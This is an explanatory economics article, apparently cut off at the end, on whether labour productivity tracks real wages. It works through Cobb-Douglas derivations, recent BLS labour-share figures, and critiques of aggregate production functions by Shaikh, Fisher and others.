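# Labour productivity as a measure of living standards: the Cobb-Douglas link between real wages and output per worker

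## Output per worker, pay and living standards

Labour productivity is the amount an economy produces per worker or per hour of work. Economists, central banks and finance ministries follow its growth as a guide to how fast living standards can rise. This assumes that pay rises in step with what workers produce. The usual justification is the Cobb-Douglas production function, a formula in which the real wage is always the same fraction of output per worker. If the formula holds, doubling output per worker also doubles average pay. If it doesn't, pay can lag or even fall while output per worker rises, and automation could cause the widest gap between the two.

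### The terms, in one bakery

Suppose a bakery employs ten people for 40 hours a week each, and a week's sales leave $12,000 after it has paid for flour, energy and other supplies. This $12,000 is the bakery's value added, which national accounts treat as its output. Output per worker is then $1,200 a week, and output per hour is $30. If the staff cut their week to 35 hours and still produce $30 an hour, output per worker drops to $1,050 but output per hour does not change. Output per hour is therefore the better measure where the data exist, but studies that include many poorer countries often use output per worker because figures on hours are scarce. Both measures use real output, which excludes price changes, so a bakery that sells the same loaves for 5 per cent more has not become more productive.

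The wage here means hourly pay including benefits, such as health insurance and the employer's social insurance contributions. The real wage adjusts this for prices, and the result depends on which prices are used. Suppose a bakery's hourly pay rises 5 per cent, the price of its bread 4 per cent, and the price of what its staff buy 3 per cent. The product wage, which is pay measured against the price of bread, rises by about 1 per cent. It matters to the owner because it is the cost of an hour's labour in loaves. The consumption wage, which is pay measured against the price of what the staff buy, rises by about 2 per cent. The two can diverge widely. The economic historian DeLong (2026) points to American high-tech producers, whose product wage has soared without a comparable rise in the consumption wage, because the relative prices of high-tech goods collapsed.

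The labour share is the fraction of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The bakery's workers receive $7,200 of its $12,000 output, so its labour share is 60 per cent. The other $4,800 covers wear on the ovens, interest, profit and taxes on production.

A production function is a formula for how much output a given quantity of capital (ovens, premises, software) and labour can yield with the available technology. The Cobb-Douglas version is Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where Y is output, K capital, L labour, A the level of technology, and α a constant between zero and one. If α is 0.4 for the bakery and the staff work 10 per cent more hours with the same ovens, output grows by a factor of 1.1^0.6, or 5.9 per cent, to about $12,710. Output per hour falls from $30 to just under $29 because there is less oven capacity for each hour worked.

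The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more hour of work with capital and technology unchanged. With the same numbers, the 401st hour of the week adds about $18. Average output per hour is higher, at $30, because it includes what the ovens contribute, while an extra hour of work doesn't come with an extra oven. Most of the argument over productivity and pay is about how these two figures are related, because productivity statistics measure the average product while standard theory links wages to the marginal product.

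### Why economists read living standards from output per worker

The strongest reason to link productivity to living standards is close to arithmetic, because the national accounts record each dollar of output as a dollar of somebody's income. *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defines productivity as the income that an average hour of work generates for workers, business owners and landlords together. Output per person equals output per hour times hours worked per person. Hours can rise only so far, so long-run growth in output per person depends mainly on output per hour, which has no known ceiling and doubles in 35 years if it grows by 2 per cent a year. This is why the American economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1994 that productivity isn't everything, but "in the long run it is almost everything". The OECD, a group of mostly rich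 countries, quotes him to introduce its compendium of productivity indicators. Auerbach, a critic of the mainstream view, sums up that view "with only slight exaggeration" as the belief that productivity growth is everything.

Labour productivity is also a convenient measure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has quarterly figures for output per hour from 1947, but a series for the median American worker's pay starts only in 1973. Other rich countries publish comparable figures. The OECD reports that GDP per hour grew in 2024 by a weighted average of 1.2 per cent across the OECD and by 2.2 per cent in the United States. Comparisons between countries are less reliable than comparisons over time. Krugman showed in July 2026 that the United States pulls sharply ahead of Europe when measured by real GDP per person, but that Europe keeps pace in a series of income measures at purchasing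 power parity, which correct for differences in price levels. *On the US-EU Debate*, a reply from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), suggests that neither picture may be right.

For a generation after the Second World War, pay and productivity in the United States rose together. In EPI's series, net output per hour, which excludes output that replaces worn-out capital, rose by 48 per cent from 1948 to early 1960, and the hourly pay of production and nonsupervisory workers rose by 44 per cent. *Productivity and Wages* (Lazear, 2019) found that average wage growth has also followed productivity growth closely across rich countries. US pay and productivity diverged in the 1970s, and economists still dispute why. EPI argues that policy had kept the two rising together and that later governments abandoned it. If EPI is right, the postwar decades are poor evidence that a law of production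 ties pay to productivity.

Boris Vujčić, Vice-President of the European Central Bank, said on 4 December 2026 that broad adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro area productivity growth over the next decade, and slower adoption about half that (EconoTimes, *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth*, 2026). At the higher range, productivity after ten years would be 3 to 4 per cent above what it would otherwise have been. The forecast does not establish whether euro area workers' pay would rise by as much.

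### An identity that holds under any theory

Some of the distance between productivity and pay is a matter of definition. Write W for hourly pay in dollars, L for hours, Y for real output, P for the price of output and C for the price of what consumers buy. The labour share is WL ÷ PY. Multiply it by output per hour, Y ÷ L, and by the price ratio, P ÷ C. Everything cancels except W ÷ C, which is the consumption wage:

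consumption wage = labour share × output per hour × (output prices ÷ consumer prices)

This result requires no assumptions about technology, competition or bargaining. Fleck, Glaser and Sprague (2011) call the relationships "definitional rather than causal" in *The compensation-productivity gap*. For small changes, growth in the consumption wage equals growth in output per hour, plus growth in the labour share, plus the difference between output price growth and consumer price growth. Pay can therefore fall behind productivity only if workers receive a smaller share of output or the things they buy become more expensive relative to the things they make.

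The latest American figures come from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November. They cover the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three quarters of GDP, and count the hours of both employees and the self-employed. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.1 per cent and real hourly pay rose 1.0 per cent, a gap of 1.1 percentage points.

The gap between productivity growth and real pay growth reflects changes in the labour share and in output prices relative to consumer prices. The labour share is unit labour costs (hourly pay divided by output per hour) divided by the price of output. Unit labour costs rose 2.4 per cent and output prices rose 4.1 per cent, so the labour share must have fallen by about 1.7 per cent, from roughly 53.9 to 53.0 per cent of output, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose 4.5 per cent in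 dollars and 1.0 per cent after inflation, so consumer prices rose about 3.5 per cent. This was about 0.6 points less than output prices, which worked in the workers' favour. Had the labour share held steady, real pay would have grown by about 2.7 per cent, faster than productivity.

The same sums for two earlier years give a different picture:

| Change in per cent, US nonfarm business | 2024 | 2025 | Year to Q3 2026 |
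|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +3.2 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| Labour share | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Output prices less consumer prices | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Real hourly pay | +2.2 | +1.4 | +1.0 |

The middle two rows are calculated by subtraction from the BLS figures, so rounding may put them off by about a tenth of a point. In 2024 the labour share barely moved, as Cobb-Douglas predicts, but real pay growth still trailed productivity growth by a full point because consumer prices rose faster than output prices. By 2026 the gap was slightly wider and had a completely different cause, a change that cannot be seen from the headline numbers alone.

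The 2024 pattern is the more common one. BLS's *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap* splits 1947 to 2015 into four periods, and consumer prices rose faster than output prices in all four, by 0.12 to 0.77 percentage points a year. One reason, as Fleck and colleagues note, is that computers, whose prices fell for decades, make up a larger share of what businesses produce than of what households buy. Another is that consumer prices include imports. The positive figure for 2026 may not last, and it is based on preliminary data that BLS is scheduled to revise on 8 December.

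### From productivity to welfare in five premises

The identity can be used to locate a gap between pay and output per worker, but not to predict one. To forecast living standards from a forecast of output per worker, an economist needs a theory that determines the labour share, and then two further steps to get from the average wage to living standards. The full inference has five premises.

1. Employers pay workers their marginal product, or a steady fraction of it. The reasoning is that a bakery will go on adding hours as long as an extra hour brings in more than it costs, and that rival employers will bid for staff whom it underpays. If it is the only employer in town it might pay $15 for an hour that adds $18. That does no harm to the inference so long as the fraction, five sixths, stays put.
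2. Marginal product is a fixed fraction of output per worker. In the bakery the fraction is $18 out of $30, or 60 per cent, and under Cobb-Douglas it equals the exponent on labour, 1−α, however many ovens or hours there are.
3. The fraction does not change over time. If new ovens and better methods lift output per hour to $40, marginal product has to go to $24. A technology that changes α itself breaks this premise even if the formula fits perfectly in any single year.
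4. Average pay stands for typical pay. An average of $18 might be a manager on $54 and nine bakers on $14. Raise the manager to $74 and the average goes up 11 per cent, while nine people out of ten have gained nothing. The labour share misses this too, since it adds the chief executive's pay to the cleaner's, a limitation that Giandrea and Sprague (2017) acknowledge in *Estimating the US labor share*.
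5. Pay stands for welfare. This takes pay at consumer prices, so it also needs the price term in the identity to stay flat, and it sets aside everything that people live on or value apart from wages.

Which premises matter depends on the purpose. A treasury needs only the first three to forecast tax receipts from wages, but it has to go beyond them to judge whether most households will notice the growth.

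Premises 1 to 3 together amount to a constant labour share, because the share equals the wage divided by marginal product, times marginal product divided by output per hour. The bakery that pays $15 has a labour share of 15/18 × 18/30, or 50 per cent. National accounts record only the result of that multiplication. When the share falls, as it did in the year to the third quarter of 2026, they do not show whether employers are paying a smaller part of what an extra hour adds or the extra hour is adding less relative to the average. Stansbury and Summers (2017) point out in a footnote to *Productivity and Pay* that a gap between average pay and average productivity tests whether workers receive their marginal product only under Cobb-Douglas. Under other technologies the gap can open while every employer pays marginal product in full. More competition for staff would push pay up towards marginal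 product, but it would not restore a marginal product that technology had pushed down relative to output per hour.

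## How Cobb-Douglas ties wages to output per worker

The link from output per worker to pay begins with competition between employers, which pushes the wage towards the marginal product of labour.

Mankiw (2006), in *How are wages and productivity related?*, explains how competition brings the wage to the marginal product of labour, in a passage reposted by the blog Cafe Hayek (2018). When an hour of work costs less than the output it adds, firms hire more hours. This raises the wage and lowers the marginal product, because each extra hour adds a little less than the one before. When an hour costs more than it adds, firms cut hours, so the wage falls and the marginal product rises. Firms stop adjusting hours when the wage equals the marginal product.

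### The derivation

Take Y = A K^α L^(1−α) and raise hours by 1 per cent, with capital and technology unchanged. Output rises by (1−α) per cent. The extra hours number L/100 and the extra output is (1−α)Y/100, so each extra hour adds (1−α)Y/L. Calculus gives the same answer exactly:

marginal product of labour = ∂Y/∂L = (1−α) A K^α L^(−α) = (1−α) Y/L

Employers hire until this equals the wage w, measured in units of output (the product wage):

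w = (1−α) Y/L

Since 1−α is constant, a 1 per cent rise in output per worker comes with a 1 per cent rise in the wage. This holds whether the rise comes from capital or technology, because both affect the wage only through Y/L. Multiplying both sides of the wage equation by L/Y gives a labour share of 1−α.

The exponents are therefore also income shares, so economists can check them against the shares that labour and capital receive. In a 1928 paper, the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas fitted the function to American manufacturing data for 1899 to 1922 and estimated exponents of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital. Labour should then have received 75 per cent of the value that industry produced, and Handsaker and Douglas (1937), in *The Theory of Marginal Productivity Tested by Data for Manufacturing*, report that it received approximately that. For the years up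 to 1916, exponents of two thirds for labour and one third for capital fitted better, and one third is still the usual textbook value of α.

With α = 1/3, output per worker is A times the cube root of capital per worker, and the wage is two thirds of output per worker. The return on capital, meaning what one unit of capital earns in a year, is one third of output per unit of capital.

| α = 1/3 | A | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Return on capital |
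|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1.33 | 8.3% |
| More capital | 1 | 27 | 3 | 2 | 3.7% |
| Better technology, same capital | 1.5 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Better technology, after capital has grown | 1.5 | 14.7 | 3.67 | 2.45 | 8.3% |

Either raising capital per worker from 8 to 27 with the same technology or raising A by 50 per cent with the same capital lifts output per worker from 2 to 3 and the wage from 1.33 to 2. The extra capital lowers the return on capital from 8.3 to 3.7 per cent, whereas the better technology raises it to 12.5 per cent, a level that is unlikely to last.

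### What the long run adds

Suppose technology, A, rises by 1 per cent. With capital fixed, output per worker, the wage and the return on capital all rise by 1 per cent. Higher output leads to more saving and investment, so capital per worker, k, grows until the return on capital falls back to its original level. The return is αA/k^(1−α), so k^(1−α) has to rise by 1 per cent. This means k rises by 1/(1−α) per cent, or 1.5 per cent when α is one third. The extra capital adds a third of that, 0.5 per cent, to output per worker, on top of the 1 per cent from technology. Output per worker and the wage both end up 1.5 per cent higher.

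Economists say that the whole gain goes to labour, which can mislead because capital still receives a third of output. In the table, capital income per worker rises from 0.67 at the start to 1.22 after capital has grown, an 84 per cent increase that matches the rise in the wage. But capital per worker, which somebody had to save for, has also grown by 84 per cent, so each unit earns the same 8.3 per cent as before, while an hour of work earns 84 per cent more.

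Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) works out where capital per worker settles when people save a fixed fraction s of income and the labour force grows at a rate n. Each year saving adds s × output per worker to capital per worker, and labour force growth reduces it by n × capital per worker, because new workers need equipping too. When the two amounts are equal, capital per worker stops changing, and the capital stock is worth s/n years of output. Under Cobb-Douglas the wage is then (1−α)(s/n)^(α/(1−α)) and the return on capital is αn/s. The starting point in the table is the steady state for a country that saves 8 per cent of its income and whose labour force grows 2 per cent a year. Its capital is worth four years of output. If it saved 18 per cent, it would end up with 27 units of capital per worker and a wage of 2.

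More saving raises the wage once. For the wage to keep growing, A has to keep growing, and if it grows at a rate g, then output per worker, capital per worker and the wage all grow at g/(1−α) in the end. (The printed article gives a lower rate for output, which would mean that capital outgrows output for ever. Solow's own equations imply equal rates.)

Capital can take decades to catch up with better technology. After the 50 per cent rise in A, the capital stock is worth 2.67 years of output instead of 4, and in Solow's model with these numbers it takes 52 years to close half of that shortfall. Solow measured output after replacing worn-out equipment. If instead 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and the country saves 28 per cent of its gross output so that it starts from the same place, half the shortfall closes in about 15 years. Slow investment holds back output per worker and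 the wage alike, so it delays the gain from better technology without opening a gap between productivity and pay.

Slow wage setting does open a gap between real wages and output per worker. A firm that signs a two-year pay deal and then finds a method that raises output per hour by 3 per cent pays the old wage until the deal runs out. Solow's model has no such delays, because the wage adjusts at once to keep everybody in work. Near the end of the article, Solow instead holds the real wage fixed. Employers then hire only as many people as are worth employing at that wage, which fixes capital per worker. With the wage fixed at 1.33 in the country that saves 8 per cent, employment can grow by only 2 per cent a year. If the labour force grows by 3 per cent, unemployment rises year after year, though people in work still earn two thirds of what they produce. Output per worker does not show this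 unemployment, since it counts only people with jobs.

Better technology raises wages in the long run under a much wider class of production functions than Cobb-Douglas. Herbert Simon proved a version of this in a 1965 book on automation, and the economics blog Digitopoly has retold the argument. Suppose a unit of output takes 0.7 hours of labour and uses up 0.4 units of capital, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The capital owner must get back 0.44 units of output, which leaves 0.56 for labour, or 0.80 an hour. A new method then takes 0.45 hours and 0.5 units of capital. It is cheaper at the old wage, so firms adopt it and compete for workers. The capital owner now gets 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for 0.45 hours of labour, a wage of 1.00. The wage would fall below 0.80 only if the interest rate rose above 28 per cent.

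Simon's argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. The wage in this example rises 25 per cent, while output per hour rises 56 per cent, or 30 per cent net of the capital used up in production. Wages and output per hour would rise equally only if the labour share stayed constant. The argument also needs a steady interest rate. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) independently reached the more general result that new technology raises average wages so long as investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, a condition the data support. The economist Ben Moll commented under the blog post that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo could overturn the result by assuming that the supply of capital responds less than perfectly to its return. Capital then stays scarce after the new technology arrives, and its owners keep part of the gain.

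### Firms with market power

Competitive hiring is a strong assumption, and critics of the theory often start there. But the proportionality needs much less than perfect competition.

Suppose every firm sells at a price 20 per cent above the cost of producing one more unit. Each firm must cut its price to sell more, so an extra unit adds only the price divided by 1.2 to its revenue. It stops hiring when the wage equals the marginal product divided by 1.2. With α = 1/3, labour receives 55.6 per cent of output instead of 66.7 per cent. The wage is 1.11 when output per worker is 2, and 1.67 when it is 3. The markup lowers the wage at both levels, but output per worker and the wage still rise by the same 50 per cent.

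Employers' power over workers has a similar effect. An employer who must raise everybody's pay to attract one more person counts those raises as part of the cost of hiring. If a 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 5 per cent more staff, the employer does best by paying five sixths of the marginal product, the same fraction as at the bakery that pays $15 for an hour worth $18. The fraction stays at five sixths however productive the staff become, as long as their readiness to leave does not change.

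The loss to workers grows in the long run because a firm with a markup also stops buying machines earlier. If investors still require a return of 8.3 per cent, the 20 per cent markup cuts capital per worker from 8 to about 6.1. The wage falls 17 per cent when the markup first appears and ends up 24 per cent below the competitive level. After that, it rises and falls in proportion to output per worker.

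Solow left this problem open in 1956, noting in a footnote that marginal revenue would have to replace marginal product and that the model would have to include the demand facing each firm. Acemoglu (2024), in *Capital and Wages*, works out a case in which a single monopolist sells the technology that all other firms use, at a fixed markup. The wage is a constant multiple of the marginal product in that case too. Pay and productivity grow at different rates only while markups or employers' power are changing.

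### The barber's pay rise

A haircut takes about as long today as it did in the eighteenth century, as UnHerd observes, yet barbers earn several times as much. If pay followed each worker's own productivity, barbers' pay should have stayed the same.

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps growing, such as manufacturing, and activities where the labour is itself the product. A half-hour piece for horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object to any attempt to use less. Because people can change jobs, wages in both kinds of activity move together over the long run. In a factory, faster production covers a pay rise, but in a concert hall the same rise leads to higher prices.

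The farmers and barbers in this example come from a problem in Mankiw's textbook. For simplicity, labour is the only cost, as Baumol assumed. A farmer grows 10 kilos of food an hour, which sells at $2 a kilo, and a barber gives two haircuts an hour. Both earn $20 an hour, so a haircut costs $10. If better farming methods raise a farmer's output to 20 kilos an hour and food still sells at $2, farmers earn $40 an hour. Barbers who earned only $20 would leave for the farms until haircuts became scarce enough to cost $20 each, and at that price barbers also earn $40 an hour.

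An hour's pay still buys the two haircuts that the barber can give in that hour, so the barber's product wage has not changed and the marginal product rule holds in the barber's shop. But the price of a haircut in terms of food has risen. If people spend a tenth of their income on haircuts, consumer prices rise by about 7 per cent and the consumption wage rises by 87 per cent in both jobs. Output per worker in the whole economy also rises by 87 per cent, if haircuts have a weight of one tenth there too. Pay grew less than productivity on the farm and more than productivity in the barber's shop, but the two grew equally in the economy as a whole. A growing gap between pay and productivity in a single industry is therefore not evidence against the theory.

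The evidence that prices rise in stagnant industries is good, but the evidence that wages rise there is weaker. Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, looked at American industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that technologically stagnant ones had rising relative prices and shrinking relative output. Munoz et al. also find that stagnant sectors' prices rise and that employment shifts towards them, but the upward pull on their real wages is muted, and many of the jobs pay little. Barbers are an awkward case, since their incomes have grown less than doctors'. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Barbers, doctors, and Baumol*, argues that the Baumol effect should be at least as strong for haircuts as for visits to the doctor, so something else must be affecting medicine. Because people change jobs slowly and some jobs are hard to enter, wages in whole occupations can lag behind average productivity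 for a long time.

### Proportional wages without Cobb-Douglas

Cobb-Douglas is the only production function with constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output) that gives labour the same share at every combination of capital and labour. This is because, if 1 per cent more labour always adds (1−α) per cent to output, output must be L^(1−α) multiplied by a function of capital alone, and constant returns make that function a multiple of K^α. But a growing economy passes through only some combinations of capital and labour, and other functions can also keep the share constant along certain paths.

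On a balanced growth path, output per worker, capital per worker and the wage all grow at the same steady rate, and the return on capital is constant. Suppose that technology is labour-augmenting, meaning that improvements in it act as if they multiplied the number of workers. Output then depends on capital, K, and effective labour, BL, where L is the number of actual workers and B is the number of "effective" workers each of them amounts to. If capital per worker grows at the same rate as B, the capital, output and marginal product of each effective worker stay constant. Output per actual worker is B times output per effective worker, and the wage is B times the marginal product of an effective worker. Both therefore grow at the same rate as B, and the ratio of the wage to output per worker stays constant.

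Solow's article gives an example, Y = (½√K + √(BL))², in which capital substitutes for labour more easily than in Cobb-Douglas and wages need not rise in proportion to output per worker. With B = 1 and one unit of capital per worker, output per worker is 2.25 and the wage is 1.50, a labour share of two thirds. If B and capital per worker both double, output per worker and the wage also double, to 4.50 and 3.00. If instead capital per worker quadruples while B stays at 1, output per worker rises 78 per cent, to 4, but the wage rises only 33 per cent, to 2, and the labour share drops to a half. In Cobb-Douglas with α = 1/3, quadrupling capital per worker would have raised both output per worker and the wage by 59 per cent.

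The wage still rises in Solow's example. Acemoglu proves more generally that with constant returns, competitive markets and unchanged technology, more capital never lowers the wage. The proof does not apply if the extra capital leads firms to automate.

Balanced growth requires technical change that can be written as labour-augmenting. Economists credit this theorem to Uzawa (1961), in *Neutral inventions and the stability of growth equilibrium*. Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, point out that Uzawa mainly proved a slightly different result, that technical change is labour-augmenting exactly when it leaves the capital share unchanged at a constant interest rate. They state the theorem itself this way: if output per worker grows at a steady rate g and the income shares of capital and labour are constant and positive, then output along that path can be written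 as a function of K and BL, with B growing at g.

Capital comes out of saved output, so on a balanced path it grows as fast as output. Hours grow more slowly, so with constant returns, output can keep up with capital only if technology multiplies the hours enough to make up the difference. If technology multiplied capital instead, effective capital would grow faster than labour and the return on capital would drift. Under Cobb-Douglas, technology does not have to multiply hours directly, because any improvement in A can be rewritten as an improvement in B. When α is one third, a 1 per cent rise in A is the same as a 1.5 per cent rise in B, and wages also rise by 1.5 per cent in the long run.

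The theorem does not explain why inventors should favour technology that multiplies labour. Jones and Scrimgeour note that economists considered this question in the 1960s without reaching a clear answer. The case for expecting balanced growth was mostly empirical and came from the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1961 listed some regularities that any theory of growth ought to reproduce. He wrote that in advanced capitalist economies, output per worker and capital per worker grow steadily, while the rate of profit, the ratio of capital to output and the shares of profits and wages show no long-run trend.

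Kaldor gave no systematic evidence for these "stylized facts". Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, checked them against American and British data from after the Second World War and found that they hold as a first approximation. For the United States, the constant trend lines put the gross return on capital at 11.1 per cent and the capital stock at 2.89 years of GDP, which multiply to a capital share of 32 per cent and so a labour share of 68 per cent. (This is the labour share of the corporate sector, so the level is not comparable with the BLS figures for all nonfarm business.)

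Growth in output per worker has slowed in both Britain and the United States since the 1970s, and British capital has risen relative to output, mainly because houses became so expensive. Neither exception breaks the link by itself, since wages can slow along with productivity. The American labour share is the serious exception, because it has not followed a constant trend since 1990. The British share fell in the 1970s and 1980s but then returned to its average of about two thirds.

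Economists have two justifications for inferring wage growth from growth in output per worker, and they fail in different circumstances. The Cobb-Douglas argument holds year by year, whether or not the economy is on a steady path. A savings boom, a collapse in the price of machines or a war that destroys half the factories would leave the labour share unchanged. The argument fails if the production function is not Cobb-Douglas, or if technology changes α, as automation may do.

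The balanced-growth argument allows for almost any production function, but it only applies to an economy that has been growing steadily for a long time, with technology of the right kind. It doesn't guarantee that wages and output per worker will grow together while capital is catching up or racing ahead. Herrendorf and colleagues left out France, Germany, Italy and Japan because all four went through long periods of catch-up growth after the war. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the labour share will return to its old level afterwards. In Solow's example, a country that saves more moves to a new balanced path with a permanently lower labour share. The wage rises during the move, but by a smaller percentage than output per worker, and the two grow in step only after the move is complete.

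On a balanced growth path, every production function with constant returns gives a flat labour share, so the decades of flat shares among Kaldor's regularities fit Cobb-Douglas and the alternatives equally well. To tell them apart, economists need episodes in which capital grew much faster or more slowly than effective labour.

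## Whether the data support Cobb-Douglas

The period Cobb and Douglas studied was of this kind. Between 1899 and 1922, employment in American manufacturing rose 61 per cent and capital more than quadrupled, so each worker had about 2.7 times as much capital by the end. Their formula, with exponents of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, followed output closely for most of that time. With 1899 set at 100, employment in 1910 was 144 and capital was 208. The formula gives output of 159 for that year, the same as the recorded figure. It was less accurate at the end of the period, giving 208 for 1922 when output was 240.

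Felipe and Adams (2005) re-estimated the function from the same data in *"A Theory of Production": The Estimation of the Cobb-Douglas Function*. Without forcing the exponents to add up to one, they got 0.81 for labour and 0.23 for capital, and the formula explained 97.5 per cent of the variation in output. They then added a steady time trend, which is how economists usually allow for improving technology and which Cobb and Douglas had left out. The exponent on capital dropped to −0.53, meaning that 10 per cent more capital would have cut output by about 5 per cent. They also tried leaving out 1921 and 1922, when output fell by nearly a quarter and then recovered, and got 0.08 for capital and 1.09 for labour. Both versions still explained about 97 per cent of the variation, so a close fit does not show that the exponents make sense.

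### What the accounts produce by themselves

The match between the exponents and the income shares persuaded economists more than how well the function fit the data. Solow remarked to Franklin Fisher that nobody would be discussing the aggregate production function if Douglas had found a labour share of 25 per cent and a capital share of 75. Several critics have argued since the 1950s that the match was bound to appear. The best-known version of this argument is Anwar Shaikh's *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, which expands a 1974 article.

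It begins with an identity. Value added consists of wages and profits, so for each hour of work

output per hour = wage + profit rate × capital per hour

where the profit rate is the year's profit per dollar of capital. For small changes, this means that

growth in output per hour = labour share × wage growth + capital share × (growth in the profit rate + growth in capital per hour)

Both lines hold in any economy, including one where the government sets wages by decree. If the shares stay constant, adding up the changes year after year gives

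output per hour = B × (capital per hour)^(capital share)

where B rises with wages and the profit rate. This has the form of a Cobb-Douglas function, with B in the place of technology.

Suppose a chain of bakeries customarily pays its staff 60 per cent of value added. Hourly pay and capital per hour each rise by about 2 per cent a year, with some fluctuation, and the profit rate stays flat. Output per hour must then grow by about 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 per cent a year. An economist who fits Cobb-Douglas to the accounts will find an exponent of about 0.4 on capital and will interpret the remaining 1.2 per cent a year as technical progress. But the 0.4 is only the owners' customary share and the 1.2 is 60 per cent of the growth in pay, so neither is evidence about the bakeries' production technology.

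To show how little the data matter, Shaikh invented an economy whose plot of output per worker against capital per worker spells the word HUMBUG. He gave it the American profit shares from Solow's 1957 study of technical change and followed Solow's procedure, which calculates each year's technical change as the growth that capital does not account for, removes it, and fits a curve to what is left. Cobb-Douglas explained 99.3 per cent of the remaining variation, with a capital exponent of 0.34, equal to the average profit share. With real data, Solow had obtained an exponent of 0.353, against an average profit share of 0.35.

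Felipe and McCombie (2010) show in *On Accounting Identities, Simulation Experiments and Aggregate Production Functions* that the same thing happens in comparisons between industries or regions, provided wages, profit rates and income shares do not differ much between them. When the regressions go wrong, it is usually because B has not followed the smooth trend the economist assumed.

The problem comes from measuring output and capital in dollars, which economists have to do because they cannot add up quantities of different goods. Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*, point out that the accounting identity that makes dollar output equal wages plus profits has no counterpart in physical quantities. A regression on tonnes of bread, numbers of ovens and hours of work could find the true exponents, but nobody can run one for a whole economy.

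### Fisher's artificial economies

Fisher had shown in the 1960s that the production functions of individual firms add up to one for the whole economy only under extreme conditions. The firms' functions must be identical except for how efficient their capital is. This left the puzzle of why Cobb-Douglas works so well on data from real economies, which break these conditions. To investigate it, Fisher (1970), in *Aggregate production functions and the explanation of wages*, built about a thousand small economies on a computer. (The paper appeared in a journal in 1971.)

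Each economy had two, four or eight firms, which all made the same product for 20 years. Every firm had its own Cobb-Douglas function, with a labour exponent that averaged 0.75 and ranged across firms from 0.7 to 0.8 in some economies and from 0.6 to 0.9 in others. Each firm also had its own type of machine, which no other firm could use. Workers moved between firms until the marginal product of labour, and so the wage, was the same everywhere. In some runs the machine stocks grew while technology stayed constant, and in others it was the other way round.

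Fisher then added up the firms' output and labour, and combined their different machines by weighting each type by its average earnings over the 20 years. By construction, the economy as a whole had no production function. He nevertheless fitted a single Cobb-Douglas function to the totals and checked whether that function's marginal product of labour predicted the wage.

The fitted functions usually explained around 99 per cent of the variation in output, and many of them predicted wages very well. *Production Functions Behaving Badly* (Fredholm, 2009) tabulates Fisher's results, in which the wage predictions were more accurate when the labour share was stable. In 467 economies the standard deviation of the labour share was under half a percentage point, and in 400 of these the typical error in the predicted wage was below 1 per cent. In the 96 economies where the standard deviation was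 above 3 points, the error was never below 2 per cent, and in 62 of them it was above 5 per cent.

Fredholm rebuilt 990 of the economies and got a similar pattern. The fit to output was above 90 per cent in 98 per cent of the runs, and it did not get worse as the labour share became less stable. So a good fit to output is no evidence that the function will predict wages, which depends on whether the labour share is steady.

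Many economists had taken the steady labour share as a sign that the economy had a Cobb-Douglas technology. Fisher concluded that "causation runs the other way", meaning that Cobb-Douglas appears to work because the share is steady. Felipe and McCombie think that the experiment favoured Cobb-Douglas more than it appears to, because every firm in it had a Cobb-Douglas function and so a constant labour share, which would help to keep the overall share steady. Fisher did not find this explanation convincing.

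Later simulations avoid the difficulty by leaving Cobb-Douglas out of the model. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in a 1982 book, modelled firms that use labour and machines in fixed proportions and look for better methods only when their profit rate drops below 16 per cent. Shaikh, in *Nonlinear Dynamics and Pseudo-Production Functions*, used a model where wages depend on unemployment and the labour share. In that model, an extra hour of work without an extra machine adds no output, so the marginal product of labour has no useful meaning. Felipe and McCombie report that Cobb-Douglas fitted the totals from both models very closely, although Shaikh had to choose the path of technical change fairly carefully.

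### Solow's reply

In a one-page comment in 1974, Solow dismissed Shaikh's article as "misconception pure and simple". He argued that when economists claim that production functions work, they mean that the function fits the data on output and inputs without using the income shares, and that its marginal products then come close to actual wages and profits. Solow ran this test on the HUMBUG data, allowing technology to improve or worsen at a steady rate. The fit was very poor and the exponent on capital was negative.

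Shaikh replied that no theory requires technical change to be steady. He fitted a wavy function of time with 16 parameters to the 38 points for B, and it explained 82 per cent of the variation. This is a weak answer, because a function with 16 parameters can fit almost anything. If technology may move in any way, Cobb-Douglas can never fail and is therefore no use for forecasting. But some real data also fail Solow's test. The 1899 to 1922 figures give a negative exponent on capital once a steady trend is included, and Felipe and Adams note that this is a standard result in later studies too.

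In 1966 Solow called the aggregate function "an illuminating parable" or else a device for handling data, to be dropped when it stopped giving good results. Fisher, Solow and Kearl (1974), in *Aggregate production functions*, ran a second round of experiments, in which firms could swap capital for labour more or less easily than Cobb-Douglas allows. They again found good results when the income shares were stable. They concluded that aggregate functions were too useful to give up, but that economists should handle them "gingerly".

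### Deriving Cobb-Douglas from firms and tasks

Another defence is that an economy could have a Cobb-Douglas production function even if none of its firms did, as Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955. In his model, each production unit needs fixed amounts of labour and other inputs per unit of output. When labour becomes cheaper, units that use a lot of it become profitable and start up. The industry therefore substitutes labour for other inputs, though no single unit can. If the units' capacity follows a power law (the Pareto distribution, with many small values and a few very large ones), the industry's production function is Cobb-Douglas, with diminishing returns to scale.

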